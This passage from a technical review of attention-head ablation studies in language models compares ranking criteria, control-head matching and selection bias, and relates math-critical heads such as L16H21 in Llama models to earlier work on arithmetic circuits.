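The score depends heavily on the choice of comparison tasks. Adding a task can only lower a head's selectivity, and a closely related task can lower it a lot. Quirke's prompts include ordinary arithmetic, dates and clock times, which probably share some of their computation. In Llama 3 8B, L16H21 ranks first for clock times, but neither it nor L15H13 is in the top five for arithmetic. L15H13 ranks fifth for dates, where removing it reduces performance by 0.787, but its selectivity is only 0.064 because removing it also reduces performance on another task by 0.723. If these heads play the same role in Llama 3.1 8B, where they are the most important heads for math, a selectivity score would rank them low for arithmetic because they also help with similar problems.

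COAR-EDIT, the editing method that Shah and colleagues built on their regression, compares averages instead of using the worst case. It starts with a separate coefficient $w_i^{(z)}$ for every component $i$ and every example $z$. For a set of target examples $S_T$ and a set of reference examples $S_R$, it then calculates a t-statistic:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(S_T) - \mu_i(S_R)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_i^2(S_T)}{|S_T|} + \dfrac{\sigma_i^2(S_R)}{|S_R|}}}$$

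Here $\mu_i(S)$ and $\sigma_i^2(S)$ are the mean and variance of the component's coefficients over the examples in $S$. The numerator is the difference between the two average effects, and the denominator is the standard error of that difference.

A positive COAR coefficient means that keeping the component helps, the opposite of the sign convention in Bair and colleagues' regression. COAR-EDIT removes the components with the largest $\tau_i$ to worsen performance on the target examples, and those with the most negative $\tau_i$ to improve it. When Shah and colleagues removed 8 of the 22,720 filters in an image model, its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences fell from 66% to 20%, while its overall accuracy held steady. They treat $k$ as a setting to tune, for example by cross-validation. Their edits used anywhere from 3 to 210 components, so a fixed $k$ of five would not have suited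 all of them.

In the following invented example, each criterion selects a different head. The first four numeric columns are losses in log-probability. The standard error is for the difference between the target loss and the average loss on the other three tasks.

| Head | Target | Code | Reading | Trivia | Standard error | Selectivity | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
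| X | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Y | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Z | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

Ranking by damage alone selects W, which is universal. Once W is filtered out, the same ranking selects X, but ablating X ruins code as well as the target task. Ranking by selectivity selects Y. Ranking by the t-statistic selects Z, which has the smallest but steadiest effect. The t-statistic also ranks X above Y because averaging over three tasks dilutes the damage to code.

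The best criterion depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to remove an ability with few side effects should prefer selectivity, but also require a minimum amount of damage. Someone who wants every head that a task depends on shouldn't subtract anything, because the task depends on W too. The t-statistic is useful when effects vary a lot from example to example, but it accounts only for that variation. If all the examples share the same random masks, an unlucky set of masks shifts a head's coefficients in the same direction on every example, and the standard error doesn't include this shift. With only 100 masks, the shift could be larger than the error from variation between examples.

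### Choosing the most damaging set

Bair and colleagues also choose the number of masks and the ablation fraction by which values yield the heads that reduce performance most when ablated. This rule can select a search that misses an important head. Suppose one search finds both dominant math heads and three irrelevant ones, and ablating them lowers performance by 35 points. Another finds L15H13, one of the dominant heads, and four moderately useful heads, for a loss of 40 points. The rule selects the second search, although it missed the other dominant head.

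A better test of recovery would be to predict the scores of masks left out of the fit, as Shah and colleagues do. Settings that produce more accurate coefficients should predict those scores better. The comparison is fair only if every setting is tested on the same held-out masks, and it takes a few dozen extra evaluations.

The rule also uses the same 100 GSM8K problems to rank the heads, compare the settings and measure the damage. The highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high, an error known as selection bias. Measuring a loss of about 40 points on 100 questions adds an error of roughly 5 points to the variation between searches. If nine searches were equally good on average, about 4 points of the winner's lead would therefore disappear on new questions. The search adds further bias because it favors heads that happen to matter for these 100 questions.

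Bair and colleagues deal with this by reporting final results on the full datasets, which helps as long as most of the questions are new. For swearing and rhyming, they drew the search prompts from the full sets. In locuslab's code, the math search takes its 100 problems from the same GSM8K task as the full evaluation, so that test probably includes them too. If the loss on the search questions is 10 points too high, the loss on the full set is too high by 10 points times the share of questions that the search used:

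| Task | Search questions | Full set | Share reused | Bias remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (GSM8K) | 100 | 1,319 | 8% | 0.8 points |
| Writing code (MBPP) | 100 | 500 | 20% | 2.0 points |
| Rhyming | 50 | 113 | 44% | 4.4 points |
| Swearing on request | 6 | 12 | 50% | 5.0 points |

The math result therefore holds even if the questions overlap. For rhyming and swearing, scoring only the unused prompts would be better, though that leaves just six for swearing.

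Searching for heads on a different dataset avoids the problem of reusing questions. When Bair and colleagues searched with a separate arithmetic test, removing the heads they found lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points on average, compared with 40.6 for heads found on GSM8K. The drops are similar, so reusing questions can't account for much of the damage.

### Whether a second search finds the same heads

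Ablating a set of heads can do a lot of damage even if another search would pick a different set. Bair and colleagues measured agreement between searches as recall, the share of the top $k$ heads in the one-shot sweep that are also in the top $k$ of a random-mask search. Increasing the number of masks from 100 to 300 raised recall from 0.50 to 0.67 for the top two heads, from 0.33 to 0.53 for the top five, and from 0.20 to 0.27 for the top ten.

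They explain that the values are low because only L16H21 and L15H13 matter much for math, so there is little reason to expect two methods to agree on the rest. This explains the low values for the top five and top ten, but a reliable search should always find the two dominant heads.

Part of the answer is that recall of the top two is a strict measure. In the run that ranked L16H21 fourth, that head counts as missed even though the final set of five included it. Searches with a recall of 0.50 may therefore have removed both dominant heads. The share of runs that place both heads in the top five would be more useful.

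The sweep is also an imperfect reference. On GSM8K, one-shot and iterative greedy search each pick five heads but share only three, a recall of 0.60. A search with 300 masks has a recall of 0.53 against the one-shot sweep, almost as high as that of the iterative search.

Repeating the search is a simple way to separate heads that matter from heads selected by chance. Suppose each search fills three of its five places at random from about 1,000 irrelevant heads. The chance that any irrelevant head appears in at least two of three searches is about 1 in 40, so a head that recurs is very likely to matter. An experimenter with 300 masks can fit them in three blocks of 100 to see which heads recur, then fit all 300 together for the final ranking. Each block should use different questions, because otherwise a head that matters only for one unusual sample of questions could recur in all three.

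Huang's ranking of GPT-2 small's heads barely changed between two halves of the prompts. But Huang removed each head alone, so the only noise came from the choice of prompts. In a random-mask search, a head's score also varies with which other heads are in each mask, and splitting the questions would not measure that noise.

### What random heads should match

Removing any five heads may do some harm, so the damage from removing a chosen set means little unless it is compared with the damage from removing random heads. The random heads should match the chosen ones in number and, if possible, in layer. Layer matters because early heads affect all later layers, so removing them can do broad damage whatever their function.

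Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used random control heads matched in number but not in layer. They compared two kinds of heads in language models that answer everyday questions about cause and effect. Content-sensitive heads respond when an irrelevant detail changes, such as a painting becoming a mountain, and abstraction-sensitive heads respond when the relation changes, such as north becoming south. Removing content-sensitive heads made the answers of the main model, Gemma 4 12B, much less like people's answers. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than removing random ones. But content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so part of the difference could come from depth. Comparing each group with random heads from the same layers would have tested this.

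Huang shows how to draw control heads from the same layers as the chosen heads. Of the five chosen heads in GPT-2 small, three are in layer 0, one is in layer 1 and one is in layer 11. Each control set therefore has three heads from layer 0, one from layer 1 and one from layer 11. The three from layer 0 must all be different, and none of the five chosen heads can be included. If the control heads were drawn independently, the same head could be picked more than once, and a chosen head could end up in its own control set.

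Huang made 1,000 such draws without running the model again, by averaging the single-head effects the sweep had already measured. This is a fair comparison for the average effect of one head, but it does not test the damage from removing five heads together, which requires a new evaluation for every control set.

The number of draws limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $B$ control sets do at least as much damage as the chosen set, Huang's p-value is

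$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

With 1,000 random draws and no matches, the p-value is 0.001. With five draws it cannot be lower than 0.17, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) draws its random components with a single fixed seed, so it cannot show how much random sets vary. It also excludes the top 20 components from the draw. It is right to exclude the chosen components, but also excluding the next-highest-ranked ones makes random removal look less harmful than it is.

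A few randomly drawn control sets are enough when the gap between their effect and that of the selected heads is very large. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the weights of GPT-2 small to find a group of 30 heads that appeared to communicate with one another. Replacing their outputs with averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text. The median loss was 1.9% for five control sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The median is a good choice because one universal head in one control set could distort the mean.

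Layer matching fails when the chosen set includes more than half of a layer's heads. If it contains 9 of a layer's 16 heads, only 7 remain, fewer than the 9 that a matched control needs. Wang had this problem in larger models and reports both layer-matched controls and controls matched only in size.

*ObserverBench* matches controls even more closely. Each control head comes from the same layer as the selected head, shares its keys and values, and is similar in how selectively it attends and in the size of its output. Output size matters because removing a large vector disturbs the stream more than removing a small one. The benchmark deliberately does not match heads on the damage their removal causes, because the controls would then do as much damage as the selected heads by design. On 256 new prompts, removing the selected heads still did much more damage than removing their controls. However,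 Bair and colleagues sometimes found several important heads that share keys and values, so a control from the same group may belong to the mechanism under study. *ObserverBench* reduces this risk by choosing controls that show little of the behaviour in question.

### Separating search, tuning and test

The following procedure keeps the questions that select the heads apart from those that measure the damage:

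1. Split the questions before the first run. For GSM8K, this could mean 100 for the search, 200 for tuning and the remaining 1,019 for the test. Split the unrelated tasks in the same way.
2. Rank the heads on the search questions. If there are enough masks, fit them in separate blocks and note which heads recur.
3. Use the tuning questions to choose the settings, the number of heads and the minimum selectivity. Put the heads back one at a time to find any that do nothing.
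4. Fix the list of heads and draw at least 19 control sets, matched by layer where possible.
5. On the test questions, score the intact model, the model without the chosen heads and the model without each control set. Then measure the collateral damage on the test questions of the unrelated tasks.

With 19 control sets, the GSM8K part of the last step takes about as much compute as 214 evaluations of 100 questions, or about twice as much as a search with 100 masks. Using fewer test questions for the controls would reduce the compute. If the experimenter changes the list of heads because of the results, the test questions have become tuning questions, and the new list needs to be tested on new questions.

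## What the searches have found and what they show

Bair and colleagues report the broadest results, covering three Llama and three Qwen models. They removed the top five heads for each of four abilities. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the points lost over three runs, with the intact model's score in brackets.

| Model | Math (GSM8K) | Writing code (MBPP) | Swearing on request | Rhyming |
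|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 ± 6.9 (32.9) | 6.9 ± 1.1 (32.2) | 73.0 ± 25.0 (100) | 32.7 ± 7.7 (41.6) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 ± 6.5 (65.7) | 10.4 ± 5.9 (46.2) | 36.0 ± 16.0 (100) | 20.1 ± 16.3 (67.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 ± 6.8 (78.5) | 11.7 ± 3.8 (58.4) | 80.0 ± 6.0 (100) | 18.3 ± 4.5 (65.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.7 ± 9.2 (63.5) | 49.0 ± 4.3 (53.6) | 21.8 ± 7.2 (100) | 17.4 ± 1.3 (29.2) |
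| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 ± 4.4 (82.6) | 34.9 ± 4.1 (37.6) | 61.2 ± 29.7 (100) | 27.7 ± 10.3 (38.9) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.3 ± 4.7 (45.8) | 36.0 ± 0.0 (36.0) | 32.6 ± 30.2 (100) | 30.1 ± 10.7 (56.6) |

Every model got worse at every task, but by very different amounts. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 60.5 of its 82.6 points on GSM8K, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 11.7 of its 58.4 points on MBPP. The swearing results are the least certain. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the standard deviation is almost as large as the mean, so at least one run probably found no important head.

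The Qwen models lost over 90% of their score on code, while the Llama models lost about 20%. Programming may depend on fewer heads in Qwen, but the heads could also control how the model lays out its answer, and a correct program scores nothing if the test software cannot find where it begins. Qwen 2.5 14B's results suggest a layout problem, because it scored exactly zero in all three runs and, even when intact, did worse than the 3B model on both code and math, which is hard to explain by ability. Reading the ablated models' answers would show which explanation is right.

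The average score on the four general benchmarks fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, but some individual scores fell further. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing the code heads lowered the HellaSwag score from 80.4 to 71.3, and removing the rhyming heads lowered it to 70.5. Four of those ten heads are in the first layer, which is also where the universal head is in both Qwen models known to have one, so the filter may have missed some heads with broad effects.

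All four general benchmarks are multiple choice, while all four abilities require the model to write its answers, so a head that matters for writing in general could look specific to code or math. Testing each ability's heads on the other three abilities would reveal this, but the model-by-model results do not include those tests.

### Other tests of the same ability

Heads that serve math in general should matter on any math test. They do in Llama 3.1 8B, but the results are less consistent in the smaller Llama models. The table shows how much performance each model lost on a test that the search had not used.

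| Model | GSM8K heads off: loss on Arithmetic | MBPP heads off: loss on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.0 of 51.7 | 2.0 of 31.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6 of 68.3 | 4.0 of 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 of 85.3 | 16.7 of 68.3 |

In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the GSM8K heads lowered the GSM8K score by more than two thirds but hardly changed the Arithmetic score. A separate search on Arithmetic found five different heads, three of which are adjacent in layer 11 and share keys and values. In the two larger models, the GSM8K and Arithmetic searches had two heads in common.

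A likely reason is that the arithmetic test requires only calculation, while GSM8K also requires the model to read a story, plan several steps and write them out. The 1B model solves only a third of the GSM8K problems, and its most important heads there may serve one of those other skills, so "GSM8K heads" would be a better name for them than "math heads".

The code heads transfer clearly only in the 8B model. Removing five random heads lowered that model's HumanEval score by 2.7 points, so the losses of 2 and 4 points in the smaller models may be no more than removing random heads would cause.

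Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, found a similar separation in Google's Gemma-9B between judging equations, such as "1338 + 88 = 1426", and judging one-sentence stories, such as one about how many apples someone has left. They searched for sets of heads in which any ten could restore at least a quarter of the performance lost without the most critical layers. Over 20 trials, the heads selected most consistently for the two tasks hardly overlapped. With a looser cutoff, the overlap was about 10%. They measured performance with a classifier applied to the model's final state, not with the model's own answers. Their result therefore shows which heads make the information available, but not which heads the answers depend on.

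### Localization and model size

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localize abilities more strongly, because removing five heads damages them more. Llama's math scores fit this conclusion when the loss is measured in points, falling by 22.8 in the 1B model and by about 41 in each of the two larger models. But the 1B model scored only 32.9 before the heads were removed, so it could not have lost 41 points. The next table gives each loss as a share of the model's original score.

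| Family and ability | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, math | 69% | 62% | 52% |
| Llama, code | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Llama, swearing | 73% | 36% | 80% |
| Llama, rhyming | 79% | 30% | 28% |
| Qwen, math | 50% | 73% | 51% |
| Qwen, code | 91% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen, swearing | 22% | 61% | 33% |
| Qwen, rhyming | 60% | 71% | 53% |

Only one of the eight rows rises steadily with model size, and it starts at 91%. Two rows fall steadily, including Llama's math scores, and the other five do neither. The evidence does not support the claim that scores fall with size either. For the 1B model's math score, the standard deviation between runs is 21% of the intact score, larger than the gap between the smallest and largest Llama models.

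One argument for the claim is that Llama's math loss rises with model size when measured relative to the share of heads removed. Five heads are about 1% of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B but only 0.5% of those in Llama 3.1 8B. However, this measure is biased toward models with more heads. If two models depended on the same number of heads to the same degree, the one with more heads in total would count as more localized.

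The smaller models also lack a control, because the figures for random heads come only from Llama 3.1 8B. Removing five of a smaller model's 512 heads could do more general damage than removing five of the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B. Transfer between tests does increase with size in the Llama models. This suggests that the larger models use the same heads for more kinds of math and code, but not that five heads matter more in them.

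### Specialist knowledge and multiple-choice questions

The search found no heads with a large effect on specialist knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, removing the top five heads lowered the chemistry score from 53.2% to 50.0% and the cybersecurity score from 45.9% to 43.3%. The biology score fell by only half a point.

L31H14, a head in the last layer, is among the top five for biology and cybersecurity in three of the four searches for each, and for Arithmetic in two of three, but it is in none of the GSM8K lists. WMDP and Arithmetic have little subject matter in common, but Bair and colleagues count both as multiple-choice tests, so L31H14 may contribute slightly to choosing among given answers.

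In the two smaller Llama models, single heads have a much larger effect of this kind:

| Test | Llama 3.2 3B, intact | L0H14 off | L0H16 off | Llama 3.2 1B, intact | L0H22 off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.4 | −36.7 | −35.9 | 45.9 | −21.3 |
| WMDP, biology | 64.5 | −41.1 | −40.1 | 56.5 | −30.5 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 45.1 | −20.3 | −18.9 | 43.6 | −17.6 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 40.7 | −15.1 | −15.1 | 36.4 | −14.0 |
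| ARC Challenge | 46.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 38.1 | −0.1 |
| GSM8K | 65.7 | −1.3 | +0.3 | 32.9 | +1.1 |

Removing any one of these heads lowers the model's score on MMLU and WMDP to close to 25%, the result of guessing among four options. Bair and colleagues call them "knowledge-based multiple-choice" heads and suggest that they help the model handle the format of the questions. The ARC Challenge results support that suggestion. Removing the heads barely affects ARC scores, although ARC also asks multiple-choice science questions. The usual evaluation software asks for a letter on MMLU and WMDP, but on ARC it compares the probabilities of the written-out answers. The heads therefore seem to matter for answering with a letter, and "knowledge" is probably the wrong word for their role.

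Other researchers have also traced letter answers to a few heads. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) finds that a sparse set of attention heads drives the choice of the answer symbol. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes earlier work on "Correct Letter Heads", which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the correct option. The heads in the Llama models must do something else, because they are in the first layer, where the input is only the individual tokens and nothing yet indicates which option is right. They might help to link each letter to the option beside it, so that later heads can use that link.

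Bair and colleagues found no such head in Llama 3.1 8B and suggest that larger models organize these tasks differently. Backup heads could also explain the result. If two first-layer heads in the 8B model could each link letters to options, neither a sweep nor a random-mask search would find them. Butler and colleagues found interactions between heads on MMLU history questions in this model, but they did not test for such a pair.

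### The same heads in studies of arithmetic

An earlier study had already identified L16H21 and L15H13, the dominant math heads of Llama 3.1 8B, using a different method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B, the version before 3.1, problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced one component's output at a time with that component's output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. Very few heads had a large effect, and three of them mattered for all four operations. At the last position, L16H21 attends to the first number, L15H13 to the second and L2H2 to the operator.

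Nikankin and colleagues also tested what information these heads carry. For each head, they blocked all earlier attention into the position it reads. The model performed as well as before, so each head copies information about a single token. The MLPs then do the calculation. A simple classifier could extract the answer from the model's state only at the last position, and only from layer 16 on. Many of the neurons there respond to rough patterns in the numbers. One, for example, responds to subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180 and makes numbers in that range more likely.

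The two heads that matter most for math therefore move the numbers to the place where the MLPs calculate, rather than doing the math themselves. This explains why removing them is so damaging, and why they could matter for any task that combines two numbers.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (*All for One*, 2025) arrived at the same two layers without examining individual heads. They gave Llama 3 8B sums of three numbers. Up to layer 14, they replaced each token's state with its average over other sums containing that token in the same place, which erased all information about the other numbers. After that, they let only the last token attend to the others. Performance stayed high as long as it could do so in layers 15 and 16. The reduced model solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model solved. Two heads picked at random would both be in those layers about once in 260 tries.

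Those two layers are not enough for multiplication. With the same restrictions, Llama 3.1 8B solved only half of the multiplication problems it could normally solve. Nikankin and colleagues also found that multiplication needed more heads. One of them, L13H18, is in three of the four GSM8K lists that Bair and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B, so it may be a real but weaker math head.

Quirke's results also give some support for L18H18, the possible backup that only iterative greedy search had placed in its top five. Quirke ranked it second for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B. Removing it alone lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.032, a small effect consistent with a head that mostly fills in for others.

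L2H2, the head that attends to the operator, is in none of the math lists, possibly because the methods differ. Nikankin and colleagues swapped in outputs from another problem, so L2H2 could pass on the wrong operator. Setting its output to zero only removes the operator information, which the model may be able to get elsewhere.

Llama-7B, an older model, shows a similar pattern with different heads. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) removed each of its 1,024 heads, one at a time, and tested the model on 1,600 two-digit problems. 976 of the removals lowered accuracy by no more than 2 points, and only three lowered it by 10 or more. Removing L17H22 lowered accuracy the most, from 74.8% to 53.4% overall and from 96.8% to 42.9% on addition.

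### Keeping only the found heads

When Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others, the model did poorly. Nikankin and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They kept six heads and all the MLPs, and the model reached about 97% of the full model's score on addition, subtraction and division. Multiplication required 20 heads to reach 90%. They measured the logit of the correct answer, rescaled so that the intact model scores 100% and a model with every component replaced by its average scores zero.

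The results are compatible because the two tests removed different things. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the other heads with their average outputs on arithmetic problems, all of which had the same four-token form. Those averages preserve any constant signal that the other heads supply, while zeros remove it. Their problems also have one step and a one-token answer, whereas GSM8K requires a whole written solution. Six heads are enough to bring the two numbers and the operator together when the other heads give their average outputs for arithmetic, but a language model can't run on those six heads alone.

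### Moving a computation to another prompt

If a head carries an instruction such as "add", copying its output into a subtraction problem should make the model add. Quirke tested this with heads that had passed three easier tests: removing them hurt performance on the task, a classifier could read the task from their outputs, and restoring their original outputs repaired the damage.

The search picked a set of five heads for each of six tasks in three models, and 13 of the 18 sets were cleanly selective. No model had a head in its sets for two different tasks. Quirke takes this as evidence against simple sharing of heads, but the selectivity score makes such overlap almost impossible. The score subtracts the damage to the worst-affected other task, so a head with a positive score on one task must have a negative score on all the others.

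A head's selectivity can also depend on how the damage is measured. In Qwen 2.5 7B, L23H12 looked selective for arithmetic by log-probability. But when the model had to write the exact answer, removing this head spoiled 11 of 120 arithmetic problems (9%) and 10% of the problems in another task, mostly clock times.

In the second test, a simple classifier identified the kind of prompt from the outputs of the five selected heads between 76% and 93% of the time. Random heads from the same layers did as well or better, so this result is weak evidence that the selected heads are special.

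The clock-time problems in Qwen 2.5 7B looked like the best evidence for a head that carries out a specific operation. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on any other task. The top head, L0H0, has most of its effect while the model reads the question. Restoring its output only at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it only at the answer positions repaired 6%.

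Quirke then copied the output of L0H0 from a problem that adds hours into a matched problem that subtracts them. The log-probability of the addition problem's answer rose by 1.209, making that answer 3.4 times as likely. In a control, Quirke copied the output between two problems with the same operation, and the log-probability of the source problem's answer rose slightly more, by 1.338. A difference in operation therefore cannot explain the rise, and the first result does not show that the head carried the instruction to add. Unrelated candidates, including impossible times, also became more likely, so the copied output seems to carry the general context of the other prompt.

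The other heads that worked during the prompt gave similar or weaker results. In the table, "repaired" is the share of the damage undone by restoring the head's output in the prompt, and "transfer" is the change in the log-probability of the other prompt's answer after copying.

| Model and task | Head | Repaired | Transfer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 82% | +1.209 | control rose more |
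| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 | no effect |
| Llama, comparing numbers | L8H11 | 95% | −0.210 | wrong direction |
| Llama, comparing numbers | L6H4 | 104% | −0.015 | almost no effect |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 | no effect |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | L8H1 | 95% | +0.126 | control had a similar effect |

Quirke also tried problems with two steps, such as $(a \pm b) \times c$. In Qwen, a direction in the residual stream clearly separated plus from minus. Adding this direction while the model wrote its answer never produced the result of the other operation in 32 attempts each way. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate in each set extends up to 11%.

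The models may still have an internal state for "add" despite these failures. Only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation received the full set of controls, and the main results for heads lack complete confidence intervals. The experiments moved only the outputs of selected heads, so they could have missed a state held in MLPs or spread over many heads.

It is also unclear whether the method could have detected a success. Quirke tested it on states known to exist. In Qwen, when a prompt did not name a task, adding a vector for one raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but the same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do the opposite. Overriding did work in a tiny model trained to add and subtract, where it raised the success rate from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random control. That result comes from one of three training runs, as the other two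 did not form a state suitable for testing.

The work on arithmetic circuits suggests another reason for the failures. If heads like L16H21 carry numbers and the MLPs calculate, copying such a head's output should change a number but not the operation. L2H2, the most obvious candidate for carrying the operation, is in none of the sets that Quirke selected for Llama.

### Heads whose removal helps

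Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched for heads that make a model worse. They tested three models with about three billion parameters on arithmetic, code and two language benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, they removed one head at a time, picked the ten whose removal seemed to help most, and tried removing all 175 sets of one to three of those heads. They then tested the best set on new questions.

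Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations. Nine of the gains were between 1.3 and 2.5 points, but SmolLM3 improved from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic and Llama 3.2 3B from 68.0% to 74.3%. The extra correct answers must have come from abilities that the models already had but that the removed heads were obstructing.

Nguyen and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show how training can produce such heads. Two tasks share an input that the first task should ignore and the second should multiply by $a$. The best possible model for the two tasks together multiplies it by $a/2$ in both, which gives each task an error of $a^2/4$. If a single head carries this input and nothing else that matters, removing that head lowers the error on the first task to zero and raises it on the second to $a^2$. It is unknown whether this happened in the language models.

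### What a large drop justifies

If removing five heads lowers a score much more than removing matched random heads, and the drop holds on new questions, it is fair to say that the behaviour depends on those heads in that model, for that test and replacement value. This causal result is useful for predicting how the same removal will affect scores on similar questions, but it does not establish that the heads contain the ability.

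Removing L0H14, one of the multiple-choice heads, from Llama 3.2 3B lowers its score on hazardous biology from 64.5% to 23.4%, slightly below chance. The model has probably lost only its ability to answer with a letter and would still give the dangerous information in its own words, so the lower score doesn't establish that the model is safer. Asking the same questions without listing the options would test this.

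The evidence on L16H21 is much better because it includes more than the effects of removing the head. The head's attention pattern, the blocked-attention test and the location of the calculation in the MLPs all support the view that it delivers a number. This description is more precise than "math head" and predicts effects outside math tests. In Llama 3 8B, for instance, the head ranks first for clock times.
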